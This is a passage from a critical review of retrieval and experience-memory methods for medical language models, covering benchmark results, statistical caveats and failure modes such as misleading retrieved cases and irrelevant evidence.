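*HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) describes a system for diagnosing heart disease that can consult several sources, including 4,000 past cases from MIMIC-IV. The researchers removed the treatment and discharge sections from these cases. For each new patient, the system retrieves the five most similar cases with their confirmed diagnoses. Experts reviewed each test patient and chose three plausible diagnoses. Top-3 accuracy compares the system's three leading diagnoses with the experts' choices.

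| Version tested on 200 MIMIC-IV patients | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-32B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.0 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Without past cases | 57.4 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Without guidelines and curated knowledge | 54.5 | 51.4 | 53.8 |

Removing the past cases reduced top-3 accuracy by an average of 4.6% (2.7 percentage points), and removing the curated knowledge reduced it by 9.5% (5.6 percentage points). The loss from removing the cases was statistically significant only for Llama. The quality of the explanations fell by 5.8% without the cases and by 18.4% without the curated knowledge.

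This result is the opposite of PACE-RAG's, where guidelines lowered the scores and similar patients raised them in one of the two datasets. The tasks may explain the difference. Guidelines set out diagnostic criteria, which are much the same everywhere. A prescription also depends on local habits and on what the patient already takes, so a hospital's own records will help more on a test that rewards matching its prescriptions.

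### How a similar record can mislead

Records with similar wording can describe problems with different causes. For example, "acute kidney failure" and "acute heart failure" share two of their four distinct words. Matching by codes avoids that mistake but can still miss why a problem occurred. Suppose two patients on warfarin both have a dangerously high INR, one because of a new antibiotic and the other because he took his tablets twice. The first may need a lower dose until the antibiotic is finished, while the second may need only his usual dose and a pill organiser. ExpRAG does not use laboratory results in its matching, so it could not distinguish a high INR from a low one.

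Near-duplicate records can reveal the answer in a test. Patients in MIMIC-IV average more than two admissions each, and a model that retrieves another admission by the same person may only need to copy it. Liu and colleagues, Huh and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues all kept test patients out of the store, but different patients' records can still share text. Hospitals often write discharge instructions from templates, and DischargeQA's wrong options are altered versions of the real instruction. Another patient's copy of the template could therefore show which option is the original. Finding the template would be useful in a hospital, but in a test it makes the model's reasoning look better than it is.

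A record can also pass on an earlier doctor's mistake. Ou and colleagues illustrate their method with a man whose INR remains low on 5 mg of warfarin a day after a heart valve replacement. In one of the two past cases retrieved for him, the record mentions a low INR, and the doctor cut the dose from 5 mg to 3 mg. A low INR normally calls for more warfarin, so the record either describes a mistake or is too compressed to follow safely. The suggested answer combines both cases into advice to raise or lower the dose gradually, without specifying which.

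Half of the 36,000 cases in *MED-COPILOT* (2026), another system that retrieves similar patients, come from a patient simulator. These artificial records avoid individual doctors' mistakes and can fill gaps in the collection, but they are not evidence of what happened to any real patient.

### When the recorded decision is wrong

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) changed past decisions to see whether the model would follow them, which the clinical studies did not do. It used requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments rather than clinical cases. It is useful here because it varied the facts of the past cases independently of the decisions recorded for them.

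The team paraphrased nine public policies and wrote 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, a guest in a rented flat wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. For each request, the team wrote three near-copies that deserved approval under the policy, such as a stay with no running water, and three that deserved denial. They showed the model one set of three as past cases, either all marked as approved, all marked as denied, or with no decisions. The table shows the share of requests that DeepSeek approved. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

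| Decision shown on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decision in the past cases from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by an average of 39.1 points, with the same facts and policy. But when the past cases showed no decisions, stronger ones made the model approve fewer requests. This may be because having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to having no water at all. Similarly, three retrieved patients with severe bleeding might make a worrying INR seem mild, though no one has tested this.

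Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other models.

| Model | Effect of changing the recorded decision to "approved" | Effect of stronger facts, no decision shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
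| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

The largest Claude and GPT models did not follow the recorded decisions, so this weakness may be becoming less common. The facts of the past cases still affected all seven models. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect of the recorded decision from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1 points.

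The team also put all the near-copies in a store and used BM25 to retrieve three for each request. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions. The shift was still 15.6 points when the team removed the request's own near-copies from the store. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift.

But correct records did not always help. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. Opus and Sol were the best at ignoring a wrong decision, yet retrieved cases with correct decisions lowered their agreement with the three people's answers by 19.7 and 15.4 points, compared with no past cases. These requests were deliberately close calls with unusually similar past cases, so the effects would probably be smaller for ordinary requests.

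A clinical version would need decisions that good doctors disagree about, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleed. Clinicians who had not seen the recorded treatment would have to assess each patient and say where more than one choice was acceptable. Researchers could then vary, one at a time, the clinical facts, the recorded treatment and the patient's later outcome. Treatment and outcome need separate tests because a medical record, unlike a refund record, may show whether the patient recovered as well as what was decided. Researchers should retrieve the cases from a real hospital's records using its usual search, and the altered records must never reach anyone treating a patient.

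Some systems avoid showing the model any individual's outcome. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) describes one that averages the vectors of similar patients and gives the model only the averages. Real matches produced better predictions than random or blank ones. Averaging prevents the model from copying a single record, but the average can still reflect a mistake that many of the hospital's doctors make.

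### Agreement with past doctors and better care

DischargeQA, TreatRAG and PACE-RAG all score a model mainly by whether it matches what doctors wrote or prescribed. This kind of score can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose the best treatment is known for each of 100 patients, and their doctors gave it to 80 of them. A system that copies the doctors also gives 80 patients the best treatment, and it scores 100% for agreement. A system that gives 90 patients the best treatment must differ from the doctors on at least 10, so it scores at most 90%.

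Huh and colleagues also counted potentially harmful drug combinations, and their figures show that matching doctors' prescriptions is a different goal from avoiding such combinations. In MIMIC-IV, 7.0% of the drug pairs doctors prescribed were potentially harmful, compared with 5.4% for the model without retrieval and 6.4% for PACE-RAG, which matched the doctors more closely. For Parkinson's disease, PACE-RAG lowered the rate from 26.2% to 23.0%, close to the doctors' 23.6%. Doctors may have good reason to prescribe a risky pair, so these figures do not prove that anyone was harmed.

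Agreement with the doctors' decisions is still useful evidence, because the doctors examined the patients and knew things they didn't write in the notes. If a model often departs from those decisions, there should be a good explanation. For some questions, such as which diagnoses a hospital recorded, it makes sense to treat the record as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues used expert reviewers, which is a better check on diagnosis because the reviewers could disagree with the original record.

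Adding outcomes to the stored cases would not show which treatment was better. Doctors tend to cut warfarin doses most for patients who are already bleeding, so large cuts may be associated with bad outcomes in the records even when they were the right choice. A model that read those records could learn to avoid the treatment that the sickest patients needed. To show that retrieved cases improve care, a study would have to compare outcomes between similar patients whose treatment was chosen with and without them, which none of these studies did.

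## Retrieving lessons stored from earlier cases

The record of a similar patient includes everything else that happened to that patient, along with any mistakes the doctors made. A lesson, such as the rule about checking the INR soon after a patient on warfarin starts an antibiotic, keeps only the part that might be useful again, so it contains no other patient's dose for the model to copy. But a language model usually decided which lesson to draw from the case.

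### How Agent Hospital learns

Li and colleagues published Agent Hospital in 2024 and revised the paper in January 2025. They call its learning method MedAgent-Zero because it uses no cases labelled by people. The language model playing the doctor never changes, and everything it learns goes into the two stores described earlier, one for cases it got right and one for rules written after it made mistakes.

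The program first chooses a disease. A language model reads an encyclopedia entry about the disease and invents a patient who has it, with an age, a medical history, symptoms and test results. Another model checks the patient against the entry. The chosen disease is the correct diagnosis, which the program hides from the doctor model.

The doctor model then chooses an examination, a diagnosis or a treatment. Correct choices go into a separate case library for each type of decision, so a search about a diagnosis doesn't return old decisions about examinations. Li and colleagues also had a model turn medical documents into multiple-choice questions and stored those in the same format, so some of the stored cases didn't involve a patient.

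After a wrong choice, the system generates a rule and keeps it only if the rule fixes the failed case. According to an appendix to the 2025 version, the system also tests each rule on questions drawn from medical documents and drops any rule that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

For a new patient, the search compares the new question with the questions that produced the stored cases and rules, not with the wording of the rules. This makes the final step more important, because that is when a language model drops unhelpful rules.

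Fixing the failed case is a fairly weak test of a rule. The model has seen the answer by the time it writes the rule, so a rule that only points to that answer will pass. One example from the paper is that people over 50 are likely to get shingles. This rule would help with a missed case of shingles, but it applies equally to a 70-year-old with a broken hip. Li and colleagues suggest that bad rules may also have caused a marked drop in the cardiology department's accuracy between its 12,000th and 14,000th simulated patients, though accuracy later recovered.

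### What the Agent Hospital tests found

The 2024 version tested the system on 72 MedQA questions about respiratory disease. GPT-4 answered 66 correctly (91.67%) with cases only, 65 (90.28%) with rules only and 67 (93.06%) with both. These differences of one or two questions are too small to show that either store adds anything to the other. For GPT-3.5 with rules only, the results table gives 79.39%, which is not a possible score out of 72. The text implies 76.39%, or 55 correct answers, so the table probably contains a misprint.

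Li and colleagues tried retrieving between zero and ten cases and rules, and settled on two of each. They don't mention a separate set of questions for this tuning. They also chose the library's size by its score on the test, where a library built from 4,000 patients did worse than one built from 2,000. Choosing settings this way inflates the final score. If ten settings are equally good and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points above the true accuracy, on average. That difference is larger than the whole range of the GPT-4 results.

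The 2025 version used all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. The table compares its method with asking the model to reason step by step and with Medprompt, an earlier method that retrieves solved questions from MedQA's training set.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Medprompt | Agent Hospital's cases and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | 83.1 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
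| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| o1-preview | 95.1 (plain question) | 95.4 | 96.2 |

The gain over the model alone shrinks from 10.3 points for GPT-3.5 to 1.1 for o1-preview, the same pattern as with other kinds of retrieved text. The lead over Medprompt is 3 to 10 questions out of 1,273, which could be chance. Even so, lessons from invented patients did about as well as real exam questions with known answers.

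In this version, accuracy was highest with three cases and four rules, and lower with more or fewer of either. Li and colleagues attribute the decline with more cases to irrelevant material. They again measured each setting on MedQA, so other questions may need different numbers of cases and rules. They also report that the rules seemed to help more than the cases, whereas in 2024 the cases had helped more, by one question.

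The gains inside the simulated hospital were much larger. On 200 new patients in each of 21 departments, diagnostic accuracy rose from 77.0% to 95.3%, and accuracy in choosing examinations rose from 66.1% to 98.8%. In psychiatry, accuracy in choosing examinations rose from 23.5% to 99.5%. The model probably knew more about psychiatric examinations than its first score suggests. It more likely learned which examination the simulator counted as right for each disease, since the same simulator produced both the practice and test patients.

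### Notes on diagnoses that look alike

Later systems store more specific lessons. *MedExpMem* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stores notes that help a model tell two easily confused diagnoses apart. It builds the notes from 6,228 teaching cases from before 2025 on Eurorad, a European radiology website, and uses 227 cases from 2025 for testing.

The model first diagnoses each older case from the images and the patient's history. When it is wrong, it uses the expert discussion published with the case to write a note headed with the two diagnoses it confused, such as "Lymphoma vs. Metastasis". The note explains why the two are easy to confuse, which findings separate them and what error the model made. It also gives if-then rules for favouring or excluding each diagnosis. The model then goes through all the cases again with its notes available, adding missing information and correcting notes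 that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

For a new case, the model picks one or two parts of the body and searches the notes filed under them for pairs that resemble the diagnoses it is considering. The search returns at most ten notes, each with a similarity above 0.9. Because of this threshold, it can return nothing, whereas a system that retrieves a fixed number of items always adds something to the prompt. Depending on the model, between 50% and 82% of the test cases received at least one note.

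In one case, a fetus had a brain malformation and cystic kidneys, which fit both Goldston syndrome and Meckel–Gruber syndrome. Without notes, the model chose Meckel–Gruber. It correctly chose Goldston after retrieving a note that Goldston is more likely when there are no extra fingers or toes, no brain tissue protruding through the back of the skull and no cleft palate. Absent findings are easy to overlook, and separate descriptions of the two diseases might not have drawn attention to them.

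The table shows accuracy on the 227 test cases, followed by the share of cases in which the notes changed a wrong answer to a right one and the share in which they did the reverse.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.6% | 61.6% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6% | 74.5% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.9% | 79.6% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
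| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 71.0% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.0% | 77.5% | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.1% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Lingshu-32B | 72.2% | 74.8% | 6.5% | 3.8% |

All seven open models improved with the notes, but each also got some cases wrong that it had got right without them. With the notes, Qwen3-VL-8B corrected about 22 errors and made 11 new ones. If the notes were as likely to cause an error as to correct one, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The smallest model corrected 19 errors and made 3 new ones, a split much less likely to arise by chance. The two Lingshu models, trained for medicine, gained least.

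Feng and colleagues conclude that 0.9 is the best threshold because Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower at 0.80 (73.1%) and 0.95 (72.8%). These scores are three or four cases below the score at 0.9, apparently on the same test. When given three PubMed articles instead of notes, the model scored 72.4%, only five fewer correct answers than with the notes. The model's own lessons may well be more useful than general literature, but this test is too small to establish that.

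*Evo-MedAgent* (Shen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) added a third store to the cases and rules. The system reads chest X-rays with the help of other programs, such as image classifiers, and the third store tracks how reliable each program has been. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 68% to 79% with GPT-5-mini and from 76% to 87% with Gemini-3 Flash. The model with the higher starting score gained just as much, unlike in Agent Hospital. Because the system used all three stores, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the lessons. The memory also grew during the test, so the scores may depend on the order of the cases.

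### Small and noisy libraries

A hospital starting with no stored lessons would have few at first, and some of them would be poor. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *EMR*, which stands for "experience mining and reuse", not "electronic medical record". In their system, copies of a model play specialists from different departments, and another copy combines their opinions.

After each practice question, a model with access to the right answer writes a general principle of 30 to 50 words, a reusable pattern of reasoning and a short account of the case. It frames the lesson as advice to follow if the question was answered correctly and as a warning if it wasn't. When a new entry closely resembles an old one, a language model merges the two or discards the new one. The system retrieves three entries for each question. Accuracy rose most as the number of retrieved entries increased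 from one to three, and adding more helped little.

On MedQA, the stored experience raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 74.3% to 81.0%. Leaving out the principles lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, the warnings by 2.6, the patterns by 2.5, and the cases by 1.2. Shi and colleagues then reduced the library, or added irrelevant and low-quality entries to it.

| Library | MedQA | MedMCQA |
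|---|---|---|
| Full | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Full, with 20% noise added | 79.3% | 76.9% |
| Full, with 40% noise added | 78.4% | 75.0% |
| One-fifth of the entries | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| One-tenth of the entries | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| None | 75.3% | 72.1% |

The paper describes the system as robust both to noise and to a small library, but the table supports this better for noise than for size. On MedQA, the system kept just over half of its gain with 40% noise, but about a quarter with a fifth of the entries. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper gives 74.3% for the system without experience in one table and 75.3% in this one, a difference as large as the whole benefit of the smallest library.

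The noise test is also fairly mild, because an irrelevant entry is easier to ignore than a confidently stated rule that is wrong about the question at hand. Yao and colleagues ran a harsher test with reversed refund decisions, but nobody has run an equivalent one on a library of medical lessons.

The practice and test questions came from two halves of the same exam, so the lessons could have conveyed medical knowledge or patterns specific to that exam. A further experiment suggests they conveyed some of both, because lessons from a different exam produced about half the gain. Qwen3-8B's score on MedMCQA rose by 3.5 points with lessons from MedQA and by 7.5 with lessons from MedMCQA itself. Its score on MedQA rose by 3.2 points with lessons from MedMCQA and by 6.7 with lessons from MedQA itself.

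In one published example, a surgical trainee accidentally cuts a tendon, and the supervising surgeon says to leave it out of the report. Asked for the trainee's next action, the models playing specialists favoured recording the error and telling the patient. The system then retrieved a lesson about distinguishing "process steps" from "final actions", and chose the option of first telling the surgeon that the error must be disclosed. The lesson helps with interpreting "next action" in an exam question, but it would rarely matter to a patient.

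Lessons written by one model also helped another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.2% on MedQA without lessons, 92.5% with lessons written by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and 94.5% with lessons written by GPT-4o. A hospital that changed its model might be able to keep its library of lessons, but it would need to test them with the new model.

### Raw episodes and abstracted skills

Instead of distilling lessons, a system could save a log of everything the model did. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, compared this approach with a store of general skills. They used MedAgentBench, which has 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. Some tasks involve finding information about a patient, and others require an action, such as ordering a drug or a referral in exactly the right format.

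To build the skills, the model attempts each practice task three times. A second model, DeepSeek V3.2, labels every step as right or wrong and writes a general instruction from it, leaving out patient identifiers, web addresses and specific values. For each new task, the system finds the five most similar practice tasks, then searches their steps for one that resembles the current situation and adds the skill from that step to the prompt. If no step has a similarity of at least 0.9, it adds nothing.

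The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly. Yang and colleagues describe A-Mem as a store of raw episodes. ExpeL is another existing system that reuses experience.

| Model | No memory | A-Mem | ExpeL | Abstracted skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.7 | 47.7 | 58.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| GLM4-32B | 23.7 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 51.0 |
| Average | 41.2 | 30.4 | 45.6 | 60.9 |

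On average, raw episodes lowered success from 41.2% to 30.4%, while abstracted skills raised it to 60.9%. About 85% of the fall came from one model, Qwen3-32B, though Yang and colleagues take the fall as proof that raw memories are harmful where records are full of patient-specific details. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, raw episodes barely changed the total, because success in finding information fell from 52.7% to 30.7% while success in taking actions rose from 44.7% to 64.7%. A log of a correctly formatted order may be a good template for the next order, even if it is a poor guide to a different patient's results.

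The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction, because the systems search their stores differently. When Yang and colleagues removed the two-stage search from their system, its success rate with Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 71.3% to 56.7%, slightly below ExpeL. Removing the skills' general logic reduced it only to 68.3%, so most of the advantage seems to come from finding the right skill. Yang and colleagues explain that a message such as "search successful" appears in many different tasks, so a system that matches only the current situation often retrieves advice for the wrong task.

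*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner estimate, using software agents. It tested GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks, giving it memories from other types of programming task in one of four forms. The model solved 52.3% of tasks with no memory, 53.4% with full logs, 53.8% with extracted workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general insights. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

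A further comparison used only insights, so that the form stayed fixed. A language model tried to guess the original task from each insight, to see which ones still contained details of that task. The most general insights beat the most specific by 1.1 points on average over three benchmarks. This supports the preference for general lessons, but the effect is far smaller than the 30-point gap between the medical systems suggests.

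Much of the medical gain probably also came from better use of the software rather than better clinical judgement. GLM4-32B often failed to produce commands in the required format, and its success on action tasks rose from 16.7% to 60.7% with the skills. That improvement would be valuable in a hospital, but it is weak evidence that the model's orders were wise.

### Better diagnoses or fewer steps

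A lesson can help a model reach a better diagnosis, or reach the same diagnosis with fewer questions, and *MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) measured both effects. A model playing the doctor starts with a simulated outpatient's main complaint and can then ask questions, request tests, and submit a diagnosis with its evidence and a treatment plan. Another model, given the reference answer, scores the submission and writes short rules about what to repeat or avoid.

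Qwen-Turbo, the doctor model, built up its rules over three passes through 500 cases. Zhang then tested it on 200 other cases, both without memory and with the three most relevant rules in the prompt.

| Measure | No memory | With rules | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction turns | 6.645 | 5.730 | <0.001 |
| Utility | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| Clinical score, from 0 to 1 | 0.335 | 0.385 | 0.37 |
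| Diagnosis exactly right | 26.0% | 29.5% | 0.71 |
| Passing clinical score | 18.0% | 25.5% | 0.20 |
| Diagnosis not dangerous | 56.5% | 63.5% | 0.37 |
| Tests requested | 1.305 | 1.355 | 0.71 |

The p-value, adjusted for the seven comparisons, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect. Only turns and utility have p-values below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The rules reduced turns by 0.915 per patient and raised utility by 0.048. Every measure of clinical quality improved, but by amounts that chance could explain.

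Utility combines quality with effort, so its improvement needs separating into parts. Zhang defines it as:

utility = 0.6 × clinical score − 0.2 × (turns / 10) − 0.1 × (tests / 3) − 0.1 × share of tests that returned nothing

The clinical score rose by 0.049, which adds 0.6 × 0.049, or about 0.030, to utility. The saved turns add 0.2 × 0.0915, or about 0.018. Running slightly more tests subtracts 0.002, and fewer useless tests must account for the remaining 0.002. So nearly two-fifths of the gain in utility comes from shorter consultations, and most of the rest depends on a rise in clinical score that is not significant by itself. The result is good evidence that the rules saved effort but only weak evidence that they improved diagnosis.

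Some of the saved turns may not have been questions to the patient. Zhang also counts a turn when the doctor model produces an unusable command, which happened 51 times across the two conditions. Even if all 51 occurred in the condition without memory, they would explain only 0.255 of the average 0.915 turns saved. Most of the saved turns were therefore questions, but asking fewer made the doctor model more efficient only if the omitted questions weren't needed.

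On the original 500 cases, the share of exactly right diagnoses rose from 9.2% without memory to 34.2% on the third pass, but by then the model had rules written about those same patients. On the 200 new cases, the share rose by only 3.5 points. Improvement on cases a system has already seen may reflect recall of the answers.

The system kept writing rules as it worked through the new cases, so that test didn't isolate the effect of old lessons either. It also received feedback from a scorer with access to the right answer, which a hospital often wouldn't have. Zhang also checked whether new rules worsened performance on earlier cases. The average clinical score fell by 0.009, which was within the margin of error, so there was no clear sign of harm.

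### When a lesson does not fit

Negative transfer is a drop in performance caused by applying an earlier case or lesson where it does not fit. Among these medical studies, MedExpMem's last column comes closest to measuring it, but it doesn't show why the notes misled the models. The most useful classification of causes comes from Kim and colleagues' study of coding agents. They examined programming tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three main causes. The clinical examples in the table are invented.

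| Cause | In programming | For the woman on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading resemblance | A memory that is similar only on the surface brings in wrong assumptions | A lesson about starting warfarin cautiously in frail older people makes the model treat her as a new user |
| False reassurance | The agent trusts a superficial check and misses a requirement | A lesson recommends confirming that the INR is in range before discharge, and hers is, because the antibiotic has only just begun to act |
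| Good practice in the wrong place | A method that usually works overrides what this task needs | A lesson recommends keeping a dose that has held the INR steady, which ignores the antibiotic |

A better search could prevent errors caused by a misleading resemblance. It would help less with the other two causes, because both of those lessons really are about patients going home on warfarin. The model has to detect that the antibiotic changes the situation, and the lesson may not mention antibiotics.

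Agent Hospital includes an extra check on the retrieved lessons, but in the coding study such a step reduced the benefit of memory. On three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% with the three most similar insights. The score was 59.8% when a language model chose the three most helpful insights from the closest 20, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the insights to suit the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task which knowledge will be needed later. This may be easier for a medical question with all its facts in the prompt, so the check is still worth testing in medicine.

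Another remedy is to write the exception into the lesson. Shi and colleagues describe an error in which a model recommended an immediate procedure to reopen a blocked heart artery, following the general rule that this is the better treatment. It did not apply the guideline's condition that clot-dissolving drugs are preferable if the procedure would be delayed by more than 120 minutes. The rule came from the model's training, but a system might distil a similar one from a run of successful cases. A useful version would need to include the time limit, and the system would need to have information on how far the patient is from a hospital that can do the procedure.

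## Expert tracing of retrieved evidence, and tests of filtering it

Kim and colleagues had medical experts check every step between the search and the answer, because grading only the final answer can't show whether the search missed a needed fact or the model left it out.

### Following each fact from search to answer

The study began with 200 questions, half from patients using an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question twice, once with the top 16 retrieved passages and once with none, for a total of 800 answers.

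The must-have statements described earlier made it possible to follow a single fact through the whole process. For the patients' questions, physicians had already marked the facts that an adequate answer must include. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split the published explanation into single facts and picked out the essential ones. A medical student who sorted 293 of these facts agreed with GPT-4o's choices 80.9% of the time, so this list is a little uncertain.

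Eighteen experts then made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students handled retrieval and selection, and nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 30,784 | 0.76 |
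| Selection | Does this reference in the answer come from this passage? | 26,032 | 0.93 |
| Answer | Is this statement in the answer factual? | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Answer | Does the answer include this must-have statement? | 7,696 | 0.74 |

The last column shows how much experts who judged the same items agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed least about whether a statement was factual, so small differences in factuality deserve some caution.

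### Losses at each stage

Precision and coverage, reported earlier as 21.8% and 40.7% overall, were much lower for exam questions (15.5% and 27.8%) than for patients' questions (28.1% and 53.6%). For 31% of all the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. An exam question describes a patient's symptoms, but the fact needed to answer it may be what separates two diagnoses, and a search by similarity can easily miss that fact.

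GPT-4o then cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the passages each model cited were irrelevant. Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the search. The researchers looked up a sample of these and could not verify the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. This measure is strict because a single false statement fails an answer, and the average answer contained about 20 statements. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. GPT-4o's six-point drop is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, so chance may account for part of it.

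Answers also became less complete. The share of must-have facts that they included fell by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama.

### Where errors and omissions came from

Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were more often wrong. For GPT-4o, 97.1% of statements citing a relevant passage were factual, compared with 95.2% of those citing an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%.

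In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited had used a 400 mg dose to examine how the body processes the drug, and did not address which dose is safe. This kind of error is easy to miss, because a clinician who checked the reference would find a real study that used the same dose. Llama made an error that is much easier to catch when it answered a question about whether a poison ivy rash is contagious. The search had returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

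These links are associations. Hard questions may produce both more irrelevant citations and more mistakes, even if the citations don't cause the mistakes.

The comparison is stronger for omissions because it uses the same facts with and without retrieval. The table shows the percentage of must-have facts that the answers included, counting each partly stated fact as half.

| Must-have facts | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
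|---|---|---|
| Search found it and the model cited it | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Search found it but the model did not cite it | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Search did not find it | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

The contrast between the first two rows probably overstates the value of citing. A model that states a fact is more likely to cite a passage about it, so the first row tends to contain facts that were in the answer anyway. The last row doesn't have this problem, because the search happened before the model wrote anything. Llama left out facts that it had included without retrieval, apparently because the passages didn't mention them.

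Averaging the first two rows, weighted by their share of the facts, gives a gain of about 1 point for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama when the search found the fact. When it didn't, the models lost 1.7 and 7.3 points. By the earlier break-even reasoning, the search would have to find nearly 60% of the facts for GPT-4o, and more than 75% for Llama, before retrieval stopped making answers less complete. These are rough estimates, but the search found far fewer facts than either would require.

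### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tested one remedy for missing evidence and one for irrelevant evidence. In the first, query reformulation, the model answers the question without retrieval, and the system then searches with that answer and its reasoning instead of the original question. For the woman on warfarin, the model's initial answer might mention that antibiotics can raise the INR, which would help the search find passages about that interaction even if the doctor's question had not mentioned it.

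The second remedy is a relevance filter, which the researchers made by training Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' verdicts on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages. The filter reads the top 256 search results and passes on the highest-ranked ones that it classifies as relevant, up to the chosen limit. If it rejects them all, the model answers without passages. The filter's F1 score against the experts was 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for the same model without the training and 0.44 for GPT-4o. Training on expert judgements therefore mattered more than using a stronger model, but the filter still made many mistakes.

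The team called the combination enhanced retrieval and tested it on 2,374 questions from five medical exam datasets that were not used to design it. The limit was 32 passages. The table shows each model's accuracy without retrieval and the change, in points, with each kind of retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Enhanced retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
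| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Enhanced retrieval beat conventional retrieval for all nine models, but for the two strongest, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, its results were within the margin of error of those without retrieval.

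Reformulation improved accuracy more than filtering did. Reformulation alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.8 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 2.4, while filtering alone raised them by 3.9 and 1.0. For the 70B model, adding the filter to reformulation added only 0.2 points.

The researchers also varied the number of passages from 1 to 64 for the two Llama models. Enhanced retrieval did better than conventional retrieval at every setting, and its advantage over no retrieval generally grew with the number of passages. The gains from conventional retrieval stayed small. This suggests that long lists of passages can help these models if most of the irrelevant ones are removed first. On the *JAMA* cases, searching Wikipedia alone lowered accuracy, and so did searching only textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines.

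### Results on clinical cases

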